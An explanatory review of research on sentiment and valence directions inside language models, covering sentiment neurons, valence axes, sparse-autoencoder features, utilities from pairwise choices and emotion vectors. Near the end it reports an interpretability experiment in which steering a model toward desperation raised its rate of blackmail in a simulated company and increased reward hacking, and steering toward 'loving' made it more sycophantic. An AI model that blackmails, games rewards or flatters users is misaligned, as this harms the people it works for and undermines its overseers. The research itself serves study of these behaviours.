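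Radford and colleagues then used the units to classify IMDB film reviews. A simple classifier using all 4,096 units was right 92.88 percent of the time, and a threshold on just one unit was right 92.30 percent of the time. That unit also affected what the network wrote. When they held it at +1, the network generated praise for hammocks and trousers, and when they held it at −1, it generated complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained favourable sentences. They suspect that this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

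The network did less well on Yelp reviews of businesses, where its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues point out that those reviews depend on hospitality and atmosphere, which reviews of products rarely mention. The network had learned a form of sentiment that was partly specific to products.

### From a neuron to a direction

In today's models there is no particular reason for sentiment to line up with a single unit, so researchers look for a direction instead. Tigges and colleagues found similar directions when they applied several methods to film-review adjectives, and they also tested whether such a direction works on other text. One of their methods, k-means, sorts activations into two clusters without using labels. Applied to 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, it gave a direction that also picked out pleasant and unpleasant words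 in the opening of a French *Harry Potter*. On ordinary web text, most tokens fell in a wide neutral middle, and only those at the extremes were clearly positive or negative.

In their main causal test, they paired favourable and unfavourable review phrases of the same length, ran the model on both, and replaced one text's projection on the sentiment direction with the other's, leaving everything else unchanged. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, this flipped the classification of real film reviews in 53.5 percent of cases, against 0.6 percent for a random direction. Getting that result required a direction optimised for its effect on the output, using only template reviews. Directions from simpler methods, such as the difference of means, flipped between 12 and 17 percent. A direction that can be used to identify sentiment accurately can therefore miss much of the information the model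 uses to produce its output.

They also checked whether the direction only marks pleasant and unpleasant vocabulary. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", both "fail" and "doubt" start at the negative end and move to the positive end by the tenth layer of GPT2-small. Across 27 negated examples, between 78 and 100 percent of the words changed sides, depending on the method used to find the direction. The model seems to represent the tone of the word in its early layers and the tone of the phrase in later ones.

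### Sentiment stored in commas

A model stores sentiment on neutral tokens such as commas as well as on emotional words. Tigges and colleagues used short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. Swapping the information stored on the phrase about John's tastes, excluding its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38 percent, and swapping the information on the commas alone reduced it by 37 percent.

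The punctuation matters more as the text gets longer. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference, the influence of the full stops gradually grew relative to that of the phrases. With 22 tokens in between, the full stops had 15 percent more influence than the phrases.

Tigges and colleagues found something similar in real film reviews. They selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100 percent. Removing the sentiment direction only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, nearly half the drop caused by removing it from every token. They call this pattern summarisation, in which the model gathers a clause's sentiment at the end of the clause and uses it when processing later tokens. Reading a sentiment direction only from the emotional words therefore misses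 a good part of what the model uses.

### An axis from nine stories

Those experiments used small models and film reviews. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and more varied text. They wrote nine very short stories, one each for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, neutrality, amusement, inspiration, joy and tenderness. In the disgust story someone finds mouldy leftovers in the fridge, and in the amusement story a puppy sneezes and falls over. A language model then wrote 50 paraphrases of each story. The researchers took the activation at the last token in the second-to-last layer, averaged it over the paraphrases of each story, and calculated the first principal component of the nine averages. They used a label only to make joy the positive end.

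Without further training, projections on this axis separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews in SST-2, a standard dataset. The AUC was 0.832 in the model Qwen3-4B. AUC is the chance that a random favourable review projects higher than a random unfavourable one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was higher on Yelp reviews (0.938) and tweets (0.927).

Radwan and colleagues say that 0.832 matches a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, which they put at 0.837. But their own appendix lists 0.951 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labels and 0.878 for one trained on 100. By the appendix figures, nine stories work slightly less well than 100 labelled reviews, which is still impressive because none of the stories is a review.

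They built the axis in 14 models. To compare the models, they projected written descriptions of 28 film clips onto each model's axis and correlated the results with how pleasant 123 viewers had found the clips.

| Model | Correlation with viewers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (six sizes, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.930 to 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.935 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.826 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.807 |
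| Gemma-4-31B | 0.715 |
| Phi-2 | 0.651 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.276 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.128 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.031 |

The smallest Qwen3 model is about as small as BLOOM-560M but scores 0.933, so size doesn't explain the failures at the bottom. Radwan and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers train modern models. But Pythia-1.4B clearly has a usable sentiment direction that the nine-story recipe misses, since Tigges and colleagues flipped over half of that model's verdicts by swapping one direction. The recipe may miss it because it uses the second-to-last layer, while Tigges and colleagues found that their directions carried over to real reviews best near the middle of the model. A low score in the table is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks such a direction.

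The nine stories also differ in ways unrelated to valence. All four unpleasant ones happen to "you", while three of the four pleasant ones are about somebody else or a puppy. As a control, the researchers replaced the content words with invented ones but kept the grammar and words like "you". The AUC fell to about 0.52, which helps to show that the axis depends on what the stories describe.

The method does not work for every emotional dimension. Radwan and colleagues wrote new stories to build an axis for arousal, but its projections had a correlation of at most 0.18 with human arousal ratings of words. The corresponding correlation for valence reached 0.70.

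They also applied the recipe to 20 other concepts, including sarcasm, urgency and envy. On average, each axis separated the two poles of its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 and the poles of the other concepts with an AUC of 0.83. They interpret the gap as a sign that the recipe finds specific concepts. The 0.83 seems at least as interesting as the gap, because an axis should score close to 0.5 on unrelated concepts. Part of the excess over 0.5 arises because they chose whichever sign of each axis gave the higher score. But stories about envy or fear are also less pleasant than stories about their opposites, so a shared good–bad component could well explain some of the rest.

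### Why removing the axis changes so little

Radwan and colleagues then removed the nine-story axis from Qwen3-4B's activations and trained a new probe to classify the SST-2 reviews. Its AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.909 for a probe trained on the complete activations. The drop was well outside the range for 20 random directions, so the axis carries sentiment. Other parts of the activations clearly carry it too, since the new probe did almost as well without the axis.

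This result can be consistent with the film-review experiment, in which removing one direction destroyed most of the model's accuracy, because the two experiments answer different questions. Tigges and colleagues removed their direction at every layer while the model was running, without retraining the model. Radwan and colleagues trained a new probe after the removal, which could use any sentiment information that was left. A model can rely heavily on one direction even though other directions contain the same information. Radwan and colleagues didn't test whether removing the axis changes Qwen3-4B's own verdicts.

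The small drop also doesn't prove that the model has several separate sentiment directions. Suppose there were only one, b, and the nine-story axis pointed only partly the same way, with a cosine of c. Removing the axis would leave a fraction

√(1 − c²)

of b's length. For c = 0.5 that is 87 percent, plenty for a new probe to use. The axis comes from stories about mouldy food and lost friends, so it would be surprising if it matched the best direction for film reviews exactly.

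### Tone and audience

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between good and bad texts a single direction captures. They wrote two versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. They wrote each version in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (including specialists and children), for a total of 3,536 texts. For each pair, they subtracted the activation of the bad version from that of the good one in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model.

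Averaged over all the events, these differences point in almost the same direction for every tone and audience. The typical cosine between a shared direction and the average difference for new events was between 0.953 and 0.975. But for a typical individual pair, the shared direction accounts for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference, so removing it leaves 83 to 91 percent of the length.

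Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one event. Much of the remainder probably comes from wording rather than sentiment, since the good and bad versions of an event have to use some different words, and those words affect the activations. But part of it varies systematically with tone. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone of a new pair from its good–bad difference far more often than chance. The change in activations from bad to good therefore differs somewhat between a formal notice and a casual message.

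Tone can also change without sentiment changing. Du and colleagues removed the shared sentiment direction from tone directions in Llama, then steered the model along what remained while the prompt asked for a different tone. GPT-4o, judging blind, chose the steered sentence as the better match for the target tone in 92.8 percent of comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered sentences kept the good or bad outcome that the prompt required. A model's good–bad signal therefore need not shift just because its prose becomes more formal, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to read sentiment from a direction.

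### One graded feature or many narrow ones

A natural objection is that the difference of means always yields a single direction, so researchers who look for one will find it. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction would split into more specific sentiment features, and sparse autoencoders seem a neutral way to check.

The design of a feature dictionary affects how an axis from bad to good appears in it. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of these dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, a feature's activation is never negative, so representing a single such axis takes at least two features, one for each end.

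Whether those are "really" one axis or two has no definite answer. Tigges and colleagues found another direction, x, that separates emotionally charged words from neutral ones. If y is the sentiment direction, then

positive = x + y

negative = x − y

and anyone who starts with the positive and negative directions can recover x and y by adding and subtracting. The two descriptions cover the same plane.

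A dictionary can also split a line much further. Suppose a model has a direction g for good, and every text has one topic, whose direction is at right angles to g. A favourable film review has the activation g + film, a favourable restaurant review g + food, and the unfavourable ones −g + film and −g + food. One dictionary has the entries good, bad, film and food, and each text uses two of them. Another has the entries "good film", "good food", "bad film" and "bad food", and each text uses one. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but training penalises the number of active features, so it favours the second dictionary, which has no general feature for good. The difference of means between good and bad texts is still 2g, which lies along the original line.

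With 100 topics, the general dictionary needs 102 entries and the narrow one needs 200. A larger dictionary therefore has more room for splitting, so the number of features partly reflects the size the researcher chose.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how training shares out its entries in a simpler case, where each entry serves only one property of the text. The total loss is then

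loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often property i occurs, nᵢ is the number of entries it gets, and Lᵢ is the error and sparsity cost that remain. An extra entry is most useful for a property that is common and still badly described. A property that lay exactly on a line would need one entry for each end and gain nothing from more. But if good texts also vary in systematic ways, as the work on tone and audience suggests, extra entries do reduce the loss. Sentiment is also common, so it should attract many.

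Two studies have searched such dictionaries for emotions, and both found many features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, took up to ten words for each of 26 emotions and collected every feature that was active on any of those words. In Gemma-2-9B this gave 8,249 features for English, including 986 for fear. These totals are not very informative, because 8,249 is about half of the dictionary. To steer the model towards fear, the researchers narrowed the 986 features down to 45.

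Wu and colleagues found that the pattern across features did distinguish good from bad. They trained a predictor on the features to estimate human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words, and it predicted valence better than arousal. The features shared by the English and Chinese emotion words predicted the ratings about as well as the full dictionary of features. They also reduced the features to three dimensions, all of which correlated with both valence and arousal, though the method used the emotion labels to arrange the words.

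Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, were more selective. They gave seven models 9,870 texts labelled with one of six emotions, and kept only features that changed the model's answer when set to zero. This left an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per emotion in each layer. In Gemma-2-9B, removing an emotion's features from one of the last layers changed up to around 80 percent of the answers that had been correct.

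Many of the features were narrow. Some models had separate features for the joy of company and the joy of achievement, and for disgust at contamination and disgust at behaviour. (The negative end of Plisiecki's valence direction in GloVe similarly has separate clusters for crime and moral condemnation.) Some features still tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48 between those for anger and disgust and 0.30 between those for joy and surprise.

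Neither study reports a single graded feature for good and bad. This is weaker evidence against such a feature than it appears, because Shu and colleagues would probably have discarded it. They sorted features by whether their effects concentrated on particular emotions, ignoring whether an effect was positive or negative, and set aside those that affected all six emotions about equally. A valence feature that made "joy" more likely and "anger", "fear", "sadness" and "disgust" less likely could easily have been among them. The discarded features may also include some that only prepare the model to name an emotion, and Shu and colleagues don't separate these from valence features.

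The dictionary evidence is therefore compatible with one underlying line, but it counts against that line being all there is. A more direct test would check whether the directions of the many narrow features for good things in one layer share a common part. They do in the invented model, where "good film" and "good food" have a cosine of 0.5, all of it due to g.

### Why text prediction would produce such a direction

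Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their network had learned sentiment so cleanly, but suggested that knowing the sentiment of a review helps a great deal in predicting its text. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the next word of a review will be either "great" or "terrible". For a network that knows nothing about the reviewer's opinion, the two are equally likely, and the choice costs one bit of information. If the opinion makes one of them 90 percent likely, the average cost falls to

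−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The network saves about half a bit, compared with the average of 1.12 bits per character that Radford's network needed. It saves something again at "recommend" or "refund", at the number of stars, and at other words that depend on whether the reviewer is pleased. A single stored number improves predictions throughout the review, so training strongly favors creating it. This also explains the commas, since an opinion from one sentence helps predict the next.

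The last step of a modern model gives a reason for the number to lie along a line. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation h with a list of numbers u for that word. Apart from some rescaling, this means that

log (P(great) / P(terrible)) = h · (u_great − u_terrible)

Adding a multiple of a direction v to h shifts this quantity by the same multiple of v · (u_great − u_terrible). If pairs like "kind" and "cruel" or "delicious" and "disgusting" differ in a similar way, moving h along v makes all the favourable words more likely. A single direction is therefore a compact way to store an evaluation that affects thousands of words.

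A good–bad direction can arise without next-word prediction. Plisiecki recovered valence from GloVe, which learns only which words tend to occur near each other. "Wonderful" appears near "celebrate" often enough that the direction follows from the statistics of text. GloVe pursues no goals and makes no choices, so finding such a direction in a system is not evidence that the system evaluates anything.

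The explanation also implies limits. Training rewards a model for tracking whatever helps predict its particular training text, and Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. More importantly, the attitude that helps with prediction is the writer's. A burglar who is delighted that an alarm failed is likely to use cheerful words in a letter about it, even though the news is bad for the homeowner.

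## Whether models represent the outcome or only the wording

The burglar's cheerful letter is a case where tone and outcome don't match. Tone is how pleasant or unpleasant the words are, and the outcome is what happens and how good or bad that is. People mostly report good news in pleasant words, so a direction that tracks only tone will also sort most outcomes correctly. The outcome test therefore requires sentences in which tone and outcome disagree, or pairs in which only the outcome changes.

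### Hard cases

| Pair of sentences | A direction for tone | A direction for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| "The tumour was benign" / "The tumour was malignant" | First somewhat higher | First much higher |
| "The bomb failed to go off" / "The bomb went off" | Both low, the first perhaps lower | First much higher |
| "The thief escaped unharmed" / "The thief broke a leg" | First higher | Depends on whose interests count |
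| "Ten people died" / "Ten thousand people died" | About equal | Second lower |
| "The flood will probably miss us" / "The flood will probably hit us" | About equal | First higher |

The tumour example is easier than it looks, because "benign" is a pleasant word and a direction that responded only to the last word would still rank the outcomes correctly. The bomb example is harder because "bomb" and "failed" are both unpleasant words, and the outcome is good only because the thing that failed was dangerous. The model has to use both what it has learned about bombs and the context, since a charge that fails to go off is bad for a demolition crew. Tigges and colleagues' example "You never fail" is easier than the bomb example, because a model can handle it by reversing the tone of one word.

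The thief's escape, like the failed alarm in the burglar's letter, has no single correct value, because its value depends on whose point of view is taken. A general evaluative axis should reflect the point of view in the text, so the projection should differ depending on whether the text continues with "The thief felt" or "The shopkeeper felt". In the gala stories, likewise, the same invitation is good for John and bad for Mark.

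The axis should rank ten thousand deaths below ten deaths, though not necessarily a thousand times lower. It should also rank ten thousand rescues above ten, so an axis that tracked only size would get one of the two wrong, as it would with profits and losses. Similarly, a likely disaster should score lower than an unlikely one.

### Changing the outcome and little else

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a test in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, changed only a number in a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The message was "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the researchers raised X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The model's activations shifted along the main axis of its emotion directions, an axis that correlates with human ratings of pleasantness.

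None of the words becomes more unpleasant as the dose rises, so this axis responds to more than vocabulary. The model seems to combine the number with what it has learned about the drug. This test alone doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that large doses of painkillers mostly appear in alarming text and the model has learned that association directly. A sentence in which a larger number is good news is the natural control for whether the axis responds to large numbers in general.

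*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested a wider range of outcomes in three small models, one Llama and two Qwen, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A typical item has three versions: "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected from", and a neutral one about receiving an email. The test used 100 pairs of good and neutral prompts and 100 pairs of bad and neutral prompts. Venkatesh measured how much more probable next words such as "congratulations" and "happy" were than words such as "noted" and "sorry". Compared with the neutral version, good news raised this score and bad news lowered it for 79 to 95 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of news.

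The models got both the good and the bad version of an item right in 69, 80 and 85 percent of cases. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50 percent, but if each score moved up or down at random, both would be right only 25 percent of the time. But the rates add little information beyond the accuracies for single prompts. In the Llama model, these were 79 percent for good news and 88 percent for bad news. If the two were independent, both would be right 70 percent of the time (0.79 × 0.88 = 0.70), and the observed rate was 69 percent.

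This design rules out a response to the topic, which stays the same, but not a response to the single words "accepted" and "rejected". In one harder item, biopsy results "came back completely benign" in the good version and came back positive in the bad one, so a usually favorable word describes the bad outcome. Venkatesh reports results separately for academia, careers and personal life, but not for items in which words and outcome conflict, so the easy items may account for most of the success.

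Researchers can also include hard cases when they build a direction. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built its valence direction from passages that include examples of relief, such as a doctor explaining that a shadow on a scan is nothing. This should make the direction less dependent on cheerful vocabulary, though most of the other pleasant passages, such as those about simmering soup and working code, also have a pleasant tone.

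### Good and bad news at different depths

Venkatesh also used activation patching to find the layers where the news has its effect, saving the activations from a good or bad version and inserting them into a run on the neutral version, one layer at a time. Good news had its largest effect 53 to 66 percent of the way through the layers, and bad news had its largest effect 14 to 27 percent of the way through. Venkatesh concludes that the model handles good and bad news through distinct processes rather than as two ends of a single axis. If so, a direction read at one layer would miss much of what drives the response to one kind of news.

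The early peak is hard to interpret. The paper defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum" change in score, but bad news should lower the score, and it isn't clear whether the sign counts. Venkatesh also offers a simpler explanation, that words like "rejected" and "denied" are easy to recognise without context. In that case the early peak would reflect wording and would be weak evidence of how models represent bad outcomes.

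The steering results also fit a single axis better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Venkatesh steered the models on 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book, using the difference between the mean good and mean neutral activations. Adding this direction raised the score for 92 to 100 percent of the prompts, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70 to 84 percent, so the same direction could usually move the score either way. The direction built from bad news was much less consistent, and its effect was strongly reversed in the Llama model.

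*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a different order. It measured how early 50 positive and 87 negative emotion words become readable from the activations of six models. The positive words became readable first in four of the six, and the negative words were more readable by the end in all six. This doesn't directly contradict Venkatesh, because emotion words are not outcomes, but it makes it less likely that models process the negative first as a general rule. Even if positive and negative do become readable at different depths, later layers could still combine the early and late signals into a common scale.

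### Utilities from pairwise choices

Another way to test for more than tone is to make a model choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

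They then looked for a utility for each outcome that would reproduce these probabilities. Their method, the Thurstonian model, treats a utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, since choices between close options vary. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that a 10 percent fall in global poverty has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and a kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 percent. If both spreads doubled, this would drop to Φ(0.4), or 66 percent.

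The formula uses only the differences between means, so adding 5 to every mean does not affect the result. The utilities therefore rank outcomes from worse to better without showing where bad ends and good begins. An axis with a meaningful zero needs a reference point, such as an outcome in which nothing changes.

The utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in under 1 percent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. The activations for a single outcome therefore contain information about how it will compare with others in the model's choices.

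*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), an early paper on reading and controlling high-level concepts inside models, had already described a utility direction in their activations.

These probes are the closest thing so far to a direction for outcomes, but tone may still explain the result. In most of the 500 descriptions, the tone matches the outcome, so a probe that responded only to the unpleasant phrase "global devastation" would still correctly rank the asteroid below the kayak. Stronger evidence would come from testing the probe on descriptions of failed bombs and benign tumours, or from showing that it predicts choices much better than a sentiment direction.

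### Magnitude

Mazeika and colleagues also varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved. They found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well:

U(N) = a ln N + b

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 10,000 adds 6.9a, the same as going from 1 to 1,000. Models that follow it rank larger rescues above smaller ones, but each extra life adds less than the one before.

How sensitive a model's ratings are to magnitude depends heavily on whether the model can compare amounts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. A ρ of 1 means doubling the amount doubles the rating, and a ρ near 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating.

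When each prompt contained only one amount, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 in the nine chat models. For GPT-5-nano it was about 0.18, so a prize 60 times larger got a rating only about twice as high (60^0.18 ≈ 2.1). When the same model rated all the amounts in one prompt, ρ rose to 0.98, and the rating was about 55 times as high. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct these values when asked instead of retrieving them from a fixed scale.

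They studied answers, not activations, but their result is a reason for caution when reading a direction from single sentences. A model that correctly ranks ten deaths and ten thousand deaths side by side could still give them almost the same projection when each appears alone. A failure on isolated sentences would then show that the direction is insensitive to magnitude in that setting, but the model itself might still be sensitive to it.

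Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the intensity of outcomes from Mazeika's list to make 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. The models also compared every version with 30 outcomes from outside its ladder. A better version should be chosen over a given outside outcome at least as often as a worse one, but this held at every step for only 59.5 percent of the pairings between a ladder and an outside outcome. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the two figures were 99.0 and 41.3 percent.

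The second test is strict, because a single dip among six steps counts as failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 92 percent of steps went the right way (0.917 to the sixth power is 0.595). A model can also pass by being insensitive, since a flat line never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but its average curve was notably flat. The base version of GLM-4.5, trained only to predict text, passed just 10.1 percent of the time, although its choices followed a clear upward trend.

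The ladders therefore show that models generally respond to how good an outcome is. But they count against the stronger claim that a model stores one precise number for each outcome and uses it in every comparison, because improving an outcome sometimes made it lose more often. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues, however, found no steady improvement with size in the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle-sized model did better than the largest one.

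### Probability

If a model accounts for probability correctly, its utility for a gamble should equal the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, a 50 percent chance of $100 should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models followed this rule more closely. The rule also held approximately when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average of its utilities for individual candidates.

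Marks and Vollberg offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of the nine chat models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was worth less. But every gamble had even odds, so these choices show sensitivity to amounts more than to probabilities. All of these results come from choices, so they don't establish that activation along a direction inside a model changes as a disaster becomes more likely.

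### Whose interests count

Some directions respond differently to a bad outcome depending on who suffers it. The pain direction in *The Pain Axis* (2026) responds to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a pain direction that responds more strongly to first-person than to third-person pain, and the change of pronoun doesn't fully explain the difference. Neither direction could serve as an impartial measure of outcomes, but both could be part of a system that evaluates events from a particular point of view.

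Choices give another way to study whose interests count. Mazeika and colleagues used their curves to calculate exchange rates between lives, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This sounds like a very strong preference, but the logarithmic curve can turn a modest preference into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a but different values of b, the exchange rate is

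N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

In an invented case with a = 0.2, a difference of 0.46 between the two values of b is enough for a rate of ten to one. If the combined spread is 1, the model would choose one life from the favoured country over one from the other only 68 percent of the time.

The preference may also depend on the answers available. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a four-point scale, on which GPT-4o had to favour one country's lives, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally. Indifference seems to be common. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, between 48.2 and 100 percent of stated preferences were "equal" or "depends" when the prompt allowed those answers.

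Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noticed that a model with no clear preference often picks "A" whichever outcome is listed first. They averaged over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 choice, and the utilities fit better. This accounts for complete indifference, but it doesn't explain why a model that consistently leans one way in a forced choice calls the options equal when allowed to. The neutral answer might reveal the model's real evaluation or might reflect training to give the socially acceptable answer, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

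### How far the utilities carry over

If utilities are a property of the model, they should stay the same when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the method with 50 outcomes and five models, asking for choices with no context or as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but for none of them when there was no context.

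A shared good–bad axis could produce the stable part of these rankings, such as the placement of nuclear war near the bottom. The finer trade-offs seem to depend on the task, so a direction fitted to utilities from one prompt would partly reflect that prompt. Models' estimates of what a person wants have related problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how much someone would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

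A model can choose consistently between outcomes without those preferences affecting its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Blind judges preferred texts written for outcomes the model ranked highly over texts written for outcomes it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written under instructions to make a strong effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

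This result counts against treating the utilities as goals that drive the model's work. It is weaker evidence against an internal representation of outcomes, since a conscientious translator can prefer one charity to another and still do equally good work for both. The outcome did make a difference in the extreme case of a sponsor with a harmful cause, where the models' texts won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against texts written with no cause attached. Training to avoid assisting with harm could explain that drop even if the models have no general scale for outcomes.

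## Positive and negative emotions, and pain

Emotions involve evaluating an outcome from somebody's point of view. When a tenant wins a dispute over rent, for example, the tenant is relieved and the landlord is annoyed. This makes emotions a natural place to look for a general good–bad axis. If a model has such an axis, joy and relief should be at one end, and fear, grief and pain at the other.

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, the most extensive study so far of how a language model represents emotions. The axis in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that shifted with the dose of Tylenol comes from this study.

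### An axis from 171 emotions

The study began with 205,200 short stories written by Claude, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Each story conveys its emotion without naming it. The topics are the same for every emotion, so the average difference between stories about fear and stories about joy shouldn't come from their subject matter.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the rest of the procedure. The researchers took activations about two thirds of the way through the model. They averaged them over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion is usually clear. The vector for an emotion is

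v = (mean over that emotion's stories) − (mean over all the stories)

This difference can still reflect features of text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that together account for half of the variation in those activations, and removed them from every emotion vector.

The first principal component of the 171 cleaned vectors accounted for about 27 percent of their variation. For the 45 emotions also covered by human ratings from 1977, it correlated with pleasantness at 0.81. The second component accounted for about 14 percent and correlated with arousal at 0.66. The vectors therefore differ most in valence, though using emotions that range from bliss to terror makes this result more likely, just as Osgood's use of varied concepts made his more likely.

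### Steering with emotions

The emotion vectors affect what the model does. One test used a simulated company in which the model could blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Steering towards "desperate" also increased reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic.

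Although desperation is unpleasant and calm is pleasant, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone is not enough to drive the blackmail. Williams points to another result in the study: steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate. If the rate simply rose as valence fell, the two should have had opposite effects.

The experiments also steered only along the vectors for particular emotions, never along the valence component itself. This component accounts for 27 percent of the vectors' total squared length, so its typical cosine with an emotion vector, ignoring sign, is about √0.27 = 0.52. A push of length 1 along a typical emotion vector moves the activation 0.52 along the valence component and √0.73 = 0.85 at right angles to it. Steering with the "desperate" vector might affect behaviour through urgency, for example, which neither happiness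 nor sadness implies. The experiments are good evidence that emotion vectors influence behaviour, but they don't show what the valence component does by itself.

### Whose emotion it is

A chat model normally plays a character, the Assistant, and the emotions in a conversation can belong to the Assistant, the user or someone in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion vectors used only for the Assistant but didn't find any. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, and the model uses both sets regardless of who the speakers are. Williams explains that the representation that leads the model to write a fearful reply as the Assistant is also active when the model predicts a fearful reply from the user, or from someone in a dialogue between two other people.

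Training on text prediction should produce this, because the same knowledge of fear helps to predict a frightened character's words in a novel, a chat or a play. But it makes the model's own evaluations hard to read from the valence component. A very negative projection could mean that the Assistant is about to object to something, that the user is grieving, or that the model is writing a tragedy. Knowing whose turn it is helps to distinguish the first two cases, but not to distinguish an objection from a tragedy that the Assistant writes at the user's request.

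### Replications in open models

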